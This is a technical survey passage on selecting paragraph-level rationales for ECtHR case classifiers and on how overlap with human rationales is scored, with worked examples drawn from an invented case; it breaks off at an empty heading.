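The lawyer's selection in the invented case, {3, 5, 6, 9}, has six switches out of a possible eleven, for a penalty of 0.55. The unbroken block {5, 6, 7, 8} has only two, for a penalty of 0.18, even though it replaces the custody record and the failed investigation with a visit to a lawyer and the lodging of a complaint. Chalkidis and colleagues expected this penalty to be useless for self-contained paragraphs, but tested it anyway.

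A selection can be short and still leave good evidence behind. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues (2019) compared the prediction from the selection with a prediction from its complement, the dropped text. If the selector has picked up all the evidence, the complement should be a poor basis for the label. Their penalty is

complement penalty = max( L − Lᶜ + h, 0 )

where L is the classification loss from the selection, Lᶜ is the loss from the complement, and h is the margin by which the complement should do worse. With L = 0.4, Lᶜ = 0.7 and h = 0.5, the penalty is 0.2. It reaches zero once Lᶜ is at least 0.9. Chalkidis and colleagues also added Lᶜ itself to the total loss, so that the model had to learn to classify from complements as well as it could. Otherwise it could satisfy the margin just by being bad at reading them.

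The margin h is hard to choose with 40 labels because cross-entropy has no upper limit, some articles are much easier to predict than others, and most are rare. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore tried two reformulations. The first compares probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. For an alleged article, the term is pᶜ − p + h, where p is the probability from the selection and pᶜ the probability from the complement. For an article the applicant did not allege, it is p − pᶜ + h. The penalty is the average over all articles.

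Suppose there are only two articles and h is 0.3. The applicant alleged Article 3, which scores 0.8 from the selection and 0.7 from the complement, so its term is 0.2. The applicant did not allege Article 5, which scores 0.3 from the selection and 0.2 from the complement, so its term is 0.4. The penalty is the average of the two terms, 0.3. In the real task, applicants allege fewer than two of the 40 articles on average, so about 38 of the terms train the model to find evidence only indirectly, by rewarding it when unalleged articles score higher from the complement than from the selection.

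The second reformulation compares the pooled vectors of the selection and the complement, without using the labels or a margin. The penalty is the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 0.96.

All three versions compare the selection with only one alternative. A selection of paragraphs 1, 5 and 6 in the invented case may easily beat its complement, but {5, 6, 9} would be better still. Chalkidis and colleagues introduced the singularity penalty to deal with this. For each case, and again on each pass through the training data, the program draws a random mask about as long as the target allows. It then calculates one of the complement penalties with the random mask in place of the complement:

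singularity penalty = (1 − cosine similarity of the two masks) × penalty against the random mask

The first factor reduces the penalty when the two masks overlap, since a selection cannot be expected to outperform a near copy of itself. Suppose the model keeps {5, 6, 9}, the random mask is {2, 5, 11}, and the penalty against it is 0.3. The masks share one paragraph of three, so their cosine similarity is 1/3 and the singularity penalty is 0.2. If the random mask were {5, 6, 10} instead, the singularity penalty would be 0.1. The random mask is also a fairer comparison than the complement in length, because it contains about as much text as the selection, while the complement usually contains more than twice as much.

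### What tuning showed

Chalkidis and colleagues tuned one weight at a time, fixing each before tuning the next. The table gives their results on the development data, averaged over five training runs. Overlap is the mean R-precision against the silver rationales, out of 100, shown with the standard deviation between runs.

| Penalties | Overlap | Share of paragraphs kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 ± 5.5 | 90% |
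| Sparsity | 39.0 ± 4.9 | 32% |
| Sparsity and continuity, weight 0.01 | 34.1 ± 6.3 | 31% |
| Sparsity and continuity, weight 0.1 | 23.9 ± 1.6 | 49% |
| Sparsity and complement, comparing losses | 38.4 ± 5.9 | 31% |
| Sparsity and complement, comparing probabilities | 32.6 ± 2.6 | 32% |
| Sparsity and complement, comparing vectors | 41.2 ± 2.1 | 32% |
| Sparsity and singularity, comparing losses | 39.0 ± 3.9 | 33% |
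| Sparsity and singularity, comparing probabilities | 42.6 ± 3.8 | 32% |
| Sparsity and singularity, comparing vectors | 35.5 ± 2.6 | 32% |

The sparsity penalty had its clearest effect on the length of the selections. The continuity penalty did not help at a weight of either 0.1 or 0.5. The higher weight also disrupted selection length. At that weight, the model kept 38% of the paragraphs, and its overlap fell to 30.0.

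The singularity penalty, which compares the selection with random masks, gave the highest overlap, but only when it compared probabilities. Comparing probabilities had been the worst version of the complement penalty. Comparing vectors worked well against the complement but poorly against random masks. Chalkidis and colleagues suspect that a random mask often shares paragraphs with the selection, so a penalty for similar vectors is too harsh. This is plausible, but it does not explain why comparing probabilities went from worst to best. Singularity beat sparsity alone by 3.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so the ranking of the better versions is uncertain.

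The model never trains on marked paragraphs, but these choices depend on them. The target share comes from the silver rationales, and Chalkidis and colleagues compared penalties using overlap scores based on the same rationales. Someone with a new collection of documents and no reference rationales would have to guess the target share and which penalties to use.

### Learning from marked paragraphs

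If reference rationales exist for the training documents, the selector can learn from them directly. Chalkidis and colleagues tried this with silver rationales, replacing the other penalties with the average difference between the model's mask and the silver mask. In the invented case, the model's selection might be {3, 5, 6, 9} and the silver rationale {3, 6, 8, 9}. They differ on two of the 12 paragraphs, so the penalty is 2/12, or 0.17. Training pushes the model to drop paragraph 5, the accusation, and select paragraph 8, the date of the complaint. On the test cases, this supervision did no better than singularity.

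DeYoung and colleagues had human-marked sentences to train on, so they could separate selection from prediction completely. In their pipeline, the selector reads one sentence at a time and learns to tell marked sentences from randomly chosen unmarked ones. The predictor, a second network, learns to assign the label from the marked sentences. The two networks share no parameters and are trained separately, so neither's training depends on the other improving first. One weakness is that the predictor is trained on correct rationales but in use receives the selector's choices, which may be wrong.

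DeYoung and colleagues trained one version of Lei and colleagues' model with labels alone and another with marked rationales as well. On MultiRC, the reading comprehension dataset, and CoS-E, the common-sense questions, training failed for the label-only version, and its selections had no overlap with the human ones. The version trained with marked rationales scored 0.46 on MultiRC and 0.33 on CoS-E for overlap on individual words, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the film reviews, the label-only version did slightly better, at 0.32 compared with 0.29. On the long clinical trial reports, both versions scored zero, while a pipeline built from two BERT models reached 0.47. That comparison partly reflects the quality of the underlying networks, because DeYoung and colleagues could not run the BERT version of Lei and colleagues' model on the longer documents.

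When it is too expensive to have people mark the text, other models can supply the marks. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a system in which a group of teacher models labels the sentences that support each feature on a list, using reports on suspected overdose deaths. A smaller model learns to find such sentences without the teachers, and a separate classifier predicts the outcome from them. In one version the classifier also receives the full report, so it doesn't have to rely on the selected sentences. Dai and Goebel use a large select-then-predict model as the teacher. Their small model learns from the teacher's selections and predictions as well as from the labels, which improved its predictions on film reviews.

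### Selections from a finished classifier

Post-hoc methods score pieces of the text for a classifier that is already trained, so they need neither marks nor a special design. They select the highest-scoring pieces, up to a chosen length. Most of these methods score words, so anyone who wants paragraphs has to combine the word scores within each paragraph, for example by averaging them.

Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain. Many classifiers summarise a document as a weighted average of word vectors, and a method can use those weights as scores. But by that stage each word's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so a high weight on "hospital" doesn't mean that the word itself mattered. DeYoung and colleagues found that attention often agreed with human rationales better than other scores did, but that removing the words it scored highly usually changed the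 prediction less than removing the words other scores ranked highly.

Gradients measure a word's influence more directly. The same calculation used to train the classifier can show how much the predicted probability would change if a word's vector changed slightly. This can be misleading when the probability is already close to 0 or 1, because changing one word then barely affects it. Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a neutral input, such as blank tokens, and turning it into the real document in small steps. It adds up the gradients along the way, so it includes the steps where the probability was still moving towards its final value.

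LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the document, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Suppose a classifier gives the invented case a probability of 0.92 for Article 3. With paragraph 6 hidden the probability is 0.60, with paragraph 12 hidden it is 0.75, and with both hidden it is 0.40. Hiding paragraph 6 lowers the probability by 0.32 when 12 is present and by 0.35 when 12 is hidden too, so paragraph 6 scores about 0.34. Paragraph 12 scores about 0.19 by the same reasoning. The appendicitis paragraph scores well because this classifier responds to the word "hospital". LIME actually uses many more altered versions and gives more weight to those closest to the original.

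Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for the best mask instead of scoring the pieces one by one. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's vector x with the vector b of an uninformative filler token:

blended word = λ × x + (1 − λ) × b

MaRC keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the mask values over hundreds of steps. The adjustments aim to raise the classifier's score for the chosen label on the blended text and lower it on the complement, where the mask is inverted. A third term in the objective penalizes long selections. HIERBERT-HA's training has much the same objectives, but MaRC optimizes them separately for each document.

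MaRC also favours unbroken passages. Each word has a weight w and a width σ, and it adds w × exp(−d²/σ) to the total of a word d places away. A standard function converts each total into a mask value between 0 and 1. If one word has a weight of 2 and a width of 4, and all other weights are zero, its mask value is 0.88. The next word gets 0.83, the one after that 0.68, and a word four places away about 0.51, which is close to neutral. A further penalty encourages large widths. With this design, MaRC's selections on film reviews matched human rationales more closely than those of LIME, integrated gradients and the other post-hoc methods compared, but processing one review could take two to three minutes. Brinner and Zarrieß describe the task as paragraph-level, although MaRC selects spans of words within a text rather than whole paragraphs.

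The original experiments used MaRC to find text that supports the correct label. When Namazov and colleagues applied it to ECtHR decisions, they used the classifier's predicted label instead, since users would not know the correct label for a new case. If the prediction is wrong, MaRC finds the text that best supports the wrong label.

In a second paper, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) train one network to classify the full text and produce a mask for each label at the same time. The network learns the masks by feeding the blended texts back into itself, but it does not learn to classify those texts better, so the selection cannot change how it reaches its prediction. They compared this network with the other approaches on film reviews and scientific abstracts, some of which have several labels. They scored each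 approach by the share of its top k words that people had also marked, where k is the number of words people marked.

A selector trained on human marks did best, with 63% on the reviews and 51% on the abstracts. The new network scored 54% and 42%, and MaRC scored 42% and 35%. A select-then-predict model like that of Lei and colleagues reached 51% on the reviews but only 27% on the abstracts, not far above the 22% that random selection scored. Its low score on the abstracts is probably partly because it makes one selection for all labels, as HIERBERT-HA does.

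### When part of the evidence is enough

The main recent advance concerns a flaw in learning from labels alone, which barely rewards a selector for finding more evidence once it has found enough to predict the label. Suppose a selector has found paragraphs 5 and 6 in the invented case, and the predictor gives Article 3 a probability of 0.97. The loss has fallen from perhaps 1.20 to 0.03. Adding the custody record and the failed investigation might raise the probability to 0.98, which would lower the loss by only 0.01. A sparsity target doesn't solve this, because the selector can fill its remaining places with irrelevant material, such as the paragraph on appendicitis, at nearly the same loss.

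In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem using beer reviews in which people had marked the rationale. They replaced some of the marked words with random words from the same review and gave the result to a trained predictor. Once more than about 60% of the words were marked ones, adding more of them did little to reduce the predictor's loss.

Their solution is to train the selector to maximize the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the selected text, while the predictor still learns from the labels. Length here means the square root of the sum of the vector's squared values. A trained encoder tends to produce longer vectors from text with features it has learned to use than from text without them. In the beer reviews, the length grew as the share of genuine words rose, and it grew faster when that share was already high.

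With BERT as the encoder, the new objective raised the overlap with human rationales on reviews of a beer's appearance from 39.0, for the best earlier method tested, to 49.9. For aroma, the score rose from 49.1 to 57.6. These are word-level F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. With a GRU, an older type of network, the scores rose less, from 67.1 to 72.7 for appearance and from 67.6 to 68.7 for aroma. Combining the new objective with the old one raised the scores further, probably because the old one gives a stronger signal early in training, when the selector has found little of the evidence. The method is appealing for the ECtHR task, where the lawyer marked all the relevant facts, but these experiments cover only words in short reviews.

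The selector and predictor can collude by using a meaningless feature, such as a punctuation mark, as a signal for the label. To address this, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds an attacker that selects text to make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat that text as uninformative. On the appearance reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, this raised the basic model's F1 score from 48.8 to 57.8.

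A GRU can select better than BERT, even though it is a much smaller network. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found the same pattern when they put both into the basic select-then-predict design. On beer aroma, the GRU had an F1 score of 41.8 and BERT had 32.0. They attribute the gap to BERT's many layers, which mix information between words until their vectors look alike, making it hard to tell evidence from filler. Their method uses BERT's earlier layers as the selector and the later ones as the predictor, and removes irrelevant words along the way. HIERBERT-HA may suffer less from this problem, since BERT reads each paragraph separately and only two layers mix information between paragraphs.

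## How overlap with human rationales is scored

A model reads the invented case of the police beating and selects paragraphs 5, 3, 7, 6 and 2, in order of confidence. The lawyer's reference rationale is {3, 5, 6, 9}. The model finds three of the lawyer's four paragraphs but misses 9, on the failed investigation. It also adds 2, on the arrest, and 7, on the visit to a lawyer. Researchers can score this result in several ways, and some make the model look much better than others.

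### Precision, recall and F1

Precision measures the correct share of the selection, and recall the share of the reference that it covers:

precision = 3/5 = 0.60

recall = 3/4 = 0.75

F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two figures. With a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1.00, F1 is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55. For the model's selection,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

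Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give an equivalent form that uses counts. It amounts to twice the number of shared paragraphs, divided by the combined size of the selection and the reference:

F1 = 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67

F1 depends heavily on how many paragraphs a model selects. Suppose the model also ranks the paragraphs it dropped, with paragraph 9 in sixth place. The table shows the scores for cutting off this ranking at different points. The last column gives the average F1 from randomly selecting the same number of paragraphs.

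| Paragraphs kept | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model rates the paragraphs the same way in every row, but F1 ranges from 0.50 to 0.80. The versions of the ECtHR model kept different shares of the paragraphs, so Chalkidis and colleagues considered F1 "less fair" for comparing them and relied mainly on mean R-precision.

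### R-precision

R-precision uses only the model's top k paragraphs, where k is the size of the reference. Here k is 4 and the top four are 5, 3, 7 and 6:

R-precision = 3/4 = 0.75

Paragraph 2, in fifth place, has no effect on R-precision. But if the model had ranked it above paragraph 6, R-precision would be 0.50, while F1 for the five paragraphs would still be 0.67. Mean R-precision is the average over all test cases.

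*Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a 2008 textbook on search, explains why the cut-off should vary with the reference. If only 8 documents are relevant, even a perfect search engine that always returns 20 has a precision of 0.40. R-precision sets the cut-off at the number of relevant documents, so a perfect engine scores 1 on every query and it makes more sense to average the scores. Precision and recall are also equal at this cut-off, since the selection and the reference are the same size. The textbook adds that it is somewhat unclear why this point in the ranking should matter. On a new case, nobody would know k, and a lawyer using a rationale-extraction program would see however many paragraphs it selected.

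In a random ranking, each of the top four places has a 4/12 chance of holding a reference paragraph, so the expected R-precision is 0.33, the reference's share of the case. Chalkidis and colleagues' random baseline also scored close to the reference's share, with 30.2 out of 100 against the silver rationales, which cover 31% of the text, and 35.1 against the gold ones, which cover 36%. A model should therefore score about five points higher against gold by chance alone.

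Chalkidis and colleagues rank only the paragraphs that a model selects. When it selects fewer than k, the number of paragraphs in the reference, the score depends on the divisor. If k is 4 and the model selects only paragraphs 5 and 6, both correct, dividing by k, as in the textbook definition, gives 0.50, while dividing by the number selected gives 1.00. Under the textbook definition, selecting too few paragraphs limits the score. For example, a model that keeps eight paragraphs of a 25-paragraph case can score at most 0.89 against a reference of nine.

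Their description doesn't make clear which divisor they used. If their random baseline kept about 30% of the paragraphs, as the models did, dividing by k would have limited its average score to about 30. It scored 35.1 against the gold rationales, which suggests that either the baseline ranked every paragraph or they used the smaller divisor.

### What a model can score without reading the case

A program that selects every paragraph has perfect recall, and its precision is s, the reference's share of the document. Its F1 is therefore

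F1 = 2 × s × 1 / (s + 1) = 2s / (1 + s)

In the invented example, s is 1/3, so F1 is 0.50. The model's F1 of 0.67 is much less impressive compared with 0.50 than with the 0.37 from selecting five paragraphs at random.

Lipton and colleagues prove that selecting everything is the best strategy for F1 when a program knows nothing about which items are relevant. If it picks c paragraphs at random and the reference has a paragraphs, it finds c × s of them on average, and

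expected F1 = 2cs / (a + c)

Doubling c doubles the top of the fraction but less than doubles the bottom, because a stays the same. The expected score therefore keeps rising until the program selects the whole document. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for the wider family of F scores, which can weight precision and recall differently. It proposes using the best score achievable without looking at the input as a general baseline.

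Many researchers instead use a random selector that picks each item with a probability equal to the share of items marked in the reference. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values in text, shows that the selector's expected precision, recall and F1 all equal that share. The share is 0.33 in the invented case, so reporting only this baseline would make the model look twice as good as an uninformed program.

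If every ECtHR case had a reference rationale of average size, selecting every paragraph would score an F1 of 0.53 against the gold rationales and 0.47 against the silver ones. None of the models that Chalkidis and colleagues tested scored that high. Mean R-precision avoids this problem because selecting extra paragraphs after the top k cannot raise it. A random ranking is a suitable baseline for R-precision, but F1 needs two baselines, a random selection and the whole document.

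Tuning a model for F1 can also make its selections too long. Lipton and colleagues show that a model whose scores are accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by keeping every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. If that best F1 is 0.50, the model should keep a paragraph with only a 25% chance of being relevant. A weak model tuned this way will return many paragraphs that are probably irrelevant.

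### Graded scores and Cohen's kappa

Post-hoc methods usually give each piece of text a score without deciding where to stop. For these, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). They lower the cut-off step by step, calculate precision and recall at each step, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Average precision is a close approximation and easier to calculate by hand. It averages the precision at each point where the ranking reaches a reference paragraph. In the model's full ranking, these paragraphs are in places 1, 2, 4 and 6:

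average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6) / 4 = 0.85

The expected value for a random ranking of the twelve paragraphs is 0.46. This is higher than the share of paragraphs in the reference, 0.33, because in a short list, ranking a reference paragraph first by chance raises the average a lot. In long documents, the expected value falls towards the reference's share. The random AUPRC in ERASER is 0.014 for the clinical trial reports and 0.594 for the short common-sense questions, so an AUPRC of 0.60 would be excellent on the reports but only about as good as guessing on the questions.

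Cohen's kappa corrects for chance within the formula itself. It also counts paragraphs that both sides leave out, which F1 ignores. The model and the lawyer agree on nine of the twelve paragraphs, since both keep three and both drop six. Their observed agreement is 0.75. The model keeps 5/12 of the paragraphs and the lawyer 4/12, so by chance they would agree on

(5/12 × 4/12) + (7/12 × 8/12) = 0.53

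kappa = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Random selections average 0, and selecting all twelve paragraphs also gives 0. This makes kappa easier to interpret than F1 when references differ in length. Researchers use kappa mostly to measure agreement between human annotators, and DeYoung and colleagues report both kappa and F1 for that purpose.

### Words, spans and paragraphs

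The score can depend even more on the unit of text than on the formula. In the next table, the lawyer and a second program mark words in the invented case instead of whole paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Lawyer | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | police officers arrested him |
| 3 | no injuries | custody record |
| 5 | two officers beat him with truncheons | two officers beat him |
| 6 | two broken ribs and bruising across his back | a hospital doctor |
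| 7 | | a lawyer |
| 9 | closed the complaint without questioning either officer | |

If every paragraph with a marked word counts as selected, the program has chosen {2, 3, 5, 6, 7} and has the same F1 as before, 0.67. Token F1 compares the individual words. The lawyer marked 23 and the program 15, but they share only the four in paragraph 5:

token F1 = 2 × 4 / (15 + 23) = 0.21

This fall is partly due to the smaller reference, since the lawyer marked a third of the paragraphs but only 15% of the words. However, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also falls, from 0.47 to 0.10. The program picked out the mention of the hospital but missed that of the broken ribs. Xu and colleagues marked words rather than paragraphs in their own ECtHR annotations because they thought scoring by paragraph "may over-estimate alignment" between models and experts.

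Scoring by word has the opposite fault of penalising differences that hardly matter. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), several language models marked the evidence for claims in scientific papers. They usually agreed on the core evidence and disagreed mostly about how much surrounding text to include. Paragraph scores would hide many such differences. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem slightly by treating common words such as "the" and "of" as unmarked when they calculate kappa.

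Intersection-over-union F1 (IOU F1) is a compromise that scores spans, or unbroken runs of words. For two spans, the intersection over union is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that either contains. DeYoung and colleagues count a span as a match if this figure is above 0.5 for any reference span, and then calculate F1 from the matches. In paragraph 5, the program's span has four of the lawyer's six words and adds none, so the figure is 4/6, or 0.67, and the span matches. None of its other four spans do. With five spans from the program and four from the lawyer,

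IOU F1 = 2 × 1 / (5 + 4) = 0.22

The threshold makes this score change abruptly. If the program had marked only "two officers", the figure would be 2/6 and IOU F1 would drop to zero. Marking the whole of paragraph 5 would also give zero, because the six words the lawyer marked are less than half of the paragraph's fourteen.

Brinner and Zarrieß use the name IoU-F1 for a score without a threshold. For each span, they take the highest intersection over union with any span in the other set. The average over the program's spans is precision, and the average over the lawyer's is recall. The program in the table would score 0.15 on this version and 0.22 on DeYoung and colleagues' version.

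Chance scores also differ greatly between units. On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß found that randomly selecting as many words as people had marked gave a token F1 of 0.31 but a span score of only 0.002. They also report token F1 averaged over 19 cut-offs, from the top 5% of words to the top 95%, most of which must select too few or too many words. If people marked a third of the words, even a perfect ranking would average only about 0.69.

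### Averaging over cases and labels

A score for a whole test set can be an average of the scores for each document, or a single score for all the selections pooled together. Suppose the test set contains the invented case and a 100-paragraph case in which the model selects 30 paragraphs, the reference also has 30, and they share nine. The F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.30, for an average of 0.48. Pooling gives 12 shared paragraphs, 35 selected and 34 in the references:

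pooled F1 = 2 × 12 / (35 + 34) = 0.35

The pooled score is lower because the long case supplies most of the paragraphs. The choice between pooling and averaging over cases matters for the ECtHR benchmark, where cases vary greatly in length. Mean R-precision gives each case equal weight, which makes sense if a user cares equally about every applicant. Pooling makes more sense if the aim is to save reading time across a whole archive.

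According to the textbook on search, one system's average precision commonly varies between about 0.1 and 0.7 from query to query, so a test set must be large and diverse. The margins that Chalkidis and colleagues report beside their scores show how much the scores varied between training runs, not how much they would change with a different set of 50 gold cases.

When a case has several labels, researchers can score one rationale for the whole case or a separate one for each label. Suppose the applicant in the invented case also complains of an unfair trial under Article 6, and the lawyer marks paragraphs 10 and 11 for it. The combined reference is {3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11}. A model that selects {3, 5, 6, 9} for the whole case has an F1 of 0.80, even though none of those paragraphs supports Article 6. Scoring each article separately gives 1.00 for Article 3 and 0 for Article 6, an average of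 0.50.

Scoring by article puts models with a single mask at a disadvantage. If such a model selects all six paragraphs, its F1 is 1.00 against the combined reference, but only 0.80 against the Article 3 reference and 0.50 against the Article 6 reference, because each article's evidence counts as an error for the other. The ECtHR gold rationales allow only the combined score, while Xu and colleagues' article-by-article annotations allow both.

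### Several annotators

If several people mark the same case, researchers can compare the model with each of them or merge their marks into one reference. Suppose a second lawyer marks {5, 6} in the invented case and a third marks {5, 6, 8, 9}. The first model's selection, {2, 3, 5, 6, 7}, has an F1 of 0.67 against the first lawyer, 0.57 against the second and 0.44 against the third. The overall result depends on the rule:

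| Rule | Merged reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best match with any lawyer | none | 0.67 |
| Average over the lawyers | none | 0.56 |
| Paragraphs that any lawyer marked | {3, 5, 6, 8, 9} | 0.60 |
| Paragraphs that most lawyers marked | {5, 6, 9} | 0.50 |
| Paragraphs that all lawyers marked | {5, 6} | 0.57 |

In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), systems select the paragraphs, figures and tables that answer a question, and each selection's score is its highest F1 against any one annotator's selection. This is reasonable if a short rationale and a long one can both be correct. But adding another annotator can raise the score and never lower it, so results are comparable only if the number of annotators is the same. The paper estimates human performance by scoring each annotator against the others on questions with at least three references.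 It calls the result a lower bound, presumably because each annotator had one fewer reference to match than a system did.

Tsukamoto and Li (2026), in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, note two problems with merging annotators' marks into one reference. Keeping only the words that all annotators marked can leave nothing, while keeping every word that anyone marked brings in doubtful choices. They used these rules to prepare training data for a hate-speech classifier and compared its output with the marks of three annotators. Training on words that anyone had marked gave a token F1 of 0.58, and training on words that all three had marked gave 0.53. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may not be reliable.

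Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, object to majority voting because it hides real differences of opinion, especially on subjective questions such as what counts as hate speech. They also use soft rationales, which give each word a value that reflects how the annotators marked it. For the three lawyers, paragraphs 5 and 6 could each have a weight of 1, paragraph 9 a weight of 2/3, and paragraphs 3 and 8 a weight of 1/3 each. The model's selection contains 70% of the total weight. Missing paragraph 9 lowers this share twice as much as missing paragraph 8, which would have no weight under a majority vote.

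In tests on English posts, Muscato and colleagues also found that the model with the best token F1 was not the one with the best IOU F1. If a paper reports only one of these scores, the choice of score may therefore affect which model appears best.

### References that leave evidence out

An incomplete reference distorts R-precision and F1 as well as precision. Against the shorter reference {5, 6}, R-precision for the model's original ranking falls from 0.75 to 0.50, because k is now 2 and only one of the top two paragraphs, 5 and 3, is in the reference. F1 for the five selected paragraphs falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

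*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) uses a score meant to avoid penalising differences in how much evidence people mark. Two people marked the passages that supported each of 186 Czech and Slovak claims, with instructions to mark as little text as possible. To compare two sets of marks, Jarolím and colleagues calculate F1 for every pair of spans across the sets. They then match the spans, using each at most once, to make the total F1 as high as possible. The score is the average F1 of the matched pairs, so unpaired spans don't lower it.

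Applied to whole paragraphs, this method divides the number of shared paragraphs by the number in the smaller set. The model's selection would score 0.75 against {3, 5, 6, 9} and 1.00 against {5, 6}. But a program that selected all twelve paragraphs would score 1.00 against both. The method therefore works only if something else limits the length of the selection. Jarolím and colleagues told the language models they tested to choose the smallest possible parts of the text. Their random baseline matched the number and length of a human annotator's spans, so it could not raise its score by selecting more text.

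## What classifiers have scored, and how far experts agree with one another

The best model from Chalkidis and colleagues had a mean R-precision (mRP) of 53.6 out of 100 on the 50 European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) cases that a lawyer marked, compared with 35.1 for random selection. In a typical case, where the lawyer marked nine of 25 paragraphs, about five of the model's top nine were among those the lawyer marked, compared with about three expected by chance. The result is best read as a baseline, because it dates from 2021 and comes from a network far smaller than current language models. It is also hard to judge how good the score is without knowing how well a second lawyer would have matched the first, and Chalkidis and colleagues employed only one.

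### The 2021 ECtHR results

The table gives the average and standard deviation of each score over five training runs. All scores are for the 50 cases with both a silver rationale, taken from the judges' citations, and a gold one, marked by the lawyer.

| Training | mRP, silver | F1, silver | mRP, gold | F1, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 30.2 ± 1.1 | 27.8 ± 1.1 | 35.1 ± 1.7 | 30.2 ± 2.2 |
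| Sparsity | 43.1 ± 6.5 | 37.3 ± 5.4 | 51.9 ± 5.7 | 45.7 ± 5.4 |
| Sparsity and complement, comparing losses | 41.0 ± 5.1 | 37.5 ± 6.7 | 48.9 ± 6.5 | 44.5 ± 6.8 |
| Sparsity and complement, comparing vectors | 43.0 ± 1.5 | 38.5 ± 1.9 | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 45.8 ± 3.3 |
| Sparsity and singularity, comparing probabilities | 45.1 ± 2.1 | 40.9 ± 2.5 | 53.6 ± 2.3 | 48.3 ± 1.2 |
| Silver rationales | 43.1 ± 5.0 | 39.1 ± 7.1 | 51.4 ± 6.7 | 46.8 ± 0.5 |

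The model whose singularity penalty compares its selection with random masks came first in every column. All five models scored about eight or nine points higher in mRP on gold than on silver, while random selection gained only five. The models' selections therefore agree somewhat better with the lawyer's than with the judges' citations. This makes sense because the models learned to predict allegations, while the judges' citations come from rulings.

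The singularity model scored higher than the model trained on silver rationales even when silver was the reference. This is surprising, but it may be due to chance variation between training runs. The uncertainty of a five-run average is the standard deviation divided by √5, which for mRP on gold is about 1.0 for the singularity model and 3.0 for the one trained on silver. Their 2.2-point gap has an uncertainty of about 3.2, so another five runs of each could easily reverse the order. The singularity model's 1.7-point lead over the model with only a sparsity penalty is just as doubtful.

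The lead over silver training looks more reliable for F1 on gold, because the silver-trained model's listed spread is only 0.5. But that spread may be a misprint, since the same model varied by 6.7 points in mRP and 7.1 in F1 on silver. A better argument for the singularity penalty is that it seems to make training more consistent. With the penalty, mRP on gold varied by 2.3 points between runs, compared with 5.7 for sparsity alone, which matters to a developer who can train the model only once.

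Only first place in the ranking of models holds up well. By mRP, the models rank the same on silver and gold rationales, apart from a tie for second place on silver. By F1, the last two models swap places between silver and gold. On all 1,000 test cases, where only silver rationales are available for the full set, the singularity model again comes first, with an mRP of 43.3. The model with only a sparsity penalty scores 39.0 and falls from second place to last among the four models tested there.

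Label accuracy would not have helped to choose between these models. When they read the full text of the test cases, all five had a micro-F1 between 72.6 and 73.1. On the development data, the models with the lowest and highest mRP (23.9 and 42.6) had almost the same micro-F1 (72.8 and 72.5).

Chalkidis and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the models' sensitivity to particular wording. Besides treating medical examinations as support for Article 3, the models treated mentions of appeals to higher courts as support for Article 5, the right to liberty, even without concrete evidence. In the invented case of the police beating, a model making this error would select paragraph 11, where the regional court dismisses an appeal.

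### Would selecting everything do better?

The best model's F1 of 48.3 on gold is below the estimate of 53 for selecting every paragraph, but that estimate is too high. It assumes that the lawyer marked 36% of every case, whereas the marked share varies, which lowers the average F1. For example, if the lawyer marks 12% of one case and 60% of another, the average share is still 36%, but selecting every paragraph gives an F1 of 21 on the first case and 75 on the second, for an average of 48.

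One result from the development data suggests a much larger correction. Silver rationales cover 30% of a development case, so the simple estimate of F1 for selecting every paragraph is 46. Without a sparsity penalty, the model kept 90% of the paragraphs and scored only 32.4 against silver. The random baseline suggests a smaller correction. It scored 30.2 on gold, and the estimate is 33 if it kept 30% of the paragraphs, as the trained models roughly did.

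Selecting every paragraph in the 50 cases would therefore probably give an F1 between the high thirties and 50. Chalkidis and colleagues did not report this figure, though anyone with the dataset could calculate it. Without it, we can't tell from the F1 scores whether the best model beats a program that simply selects every paragraph. All five models do clearly beat chance on mRP.

### Later scores on the same cases

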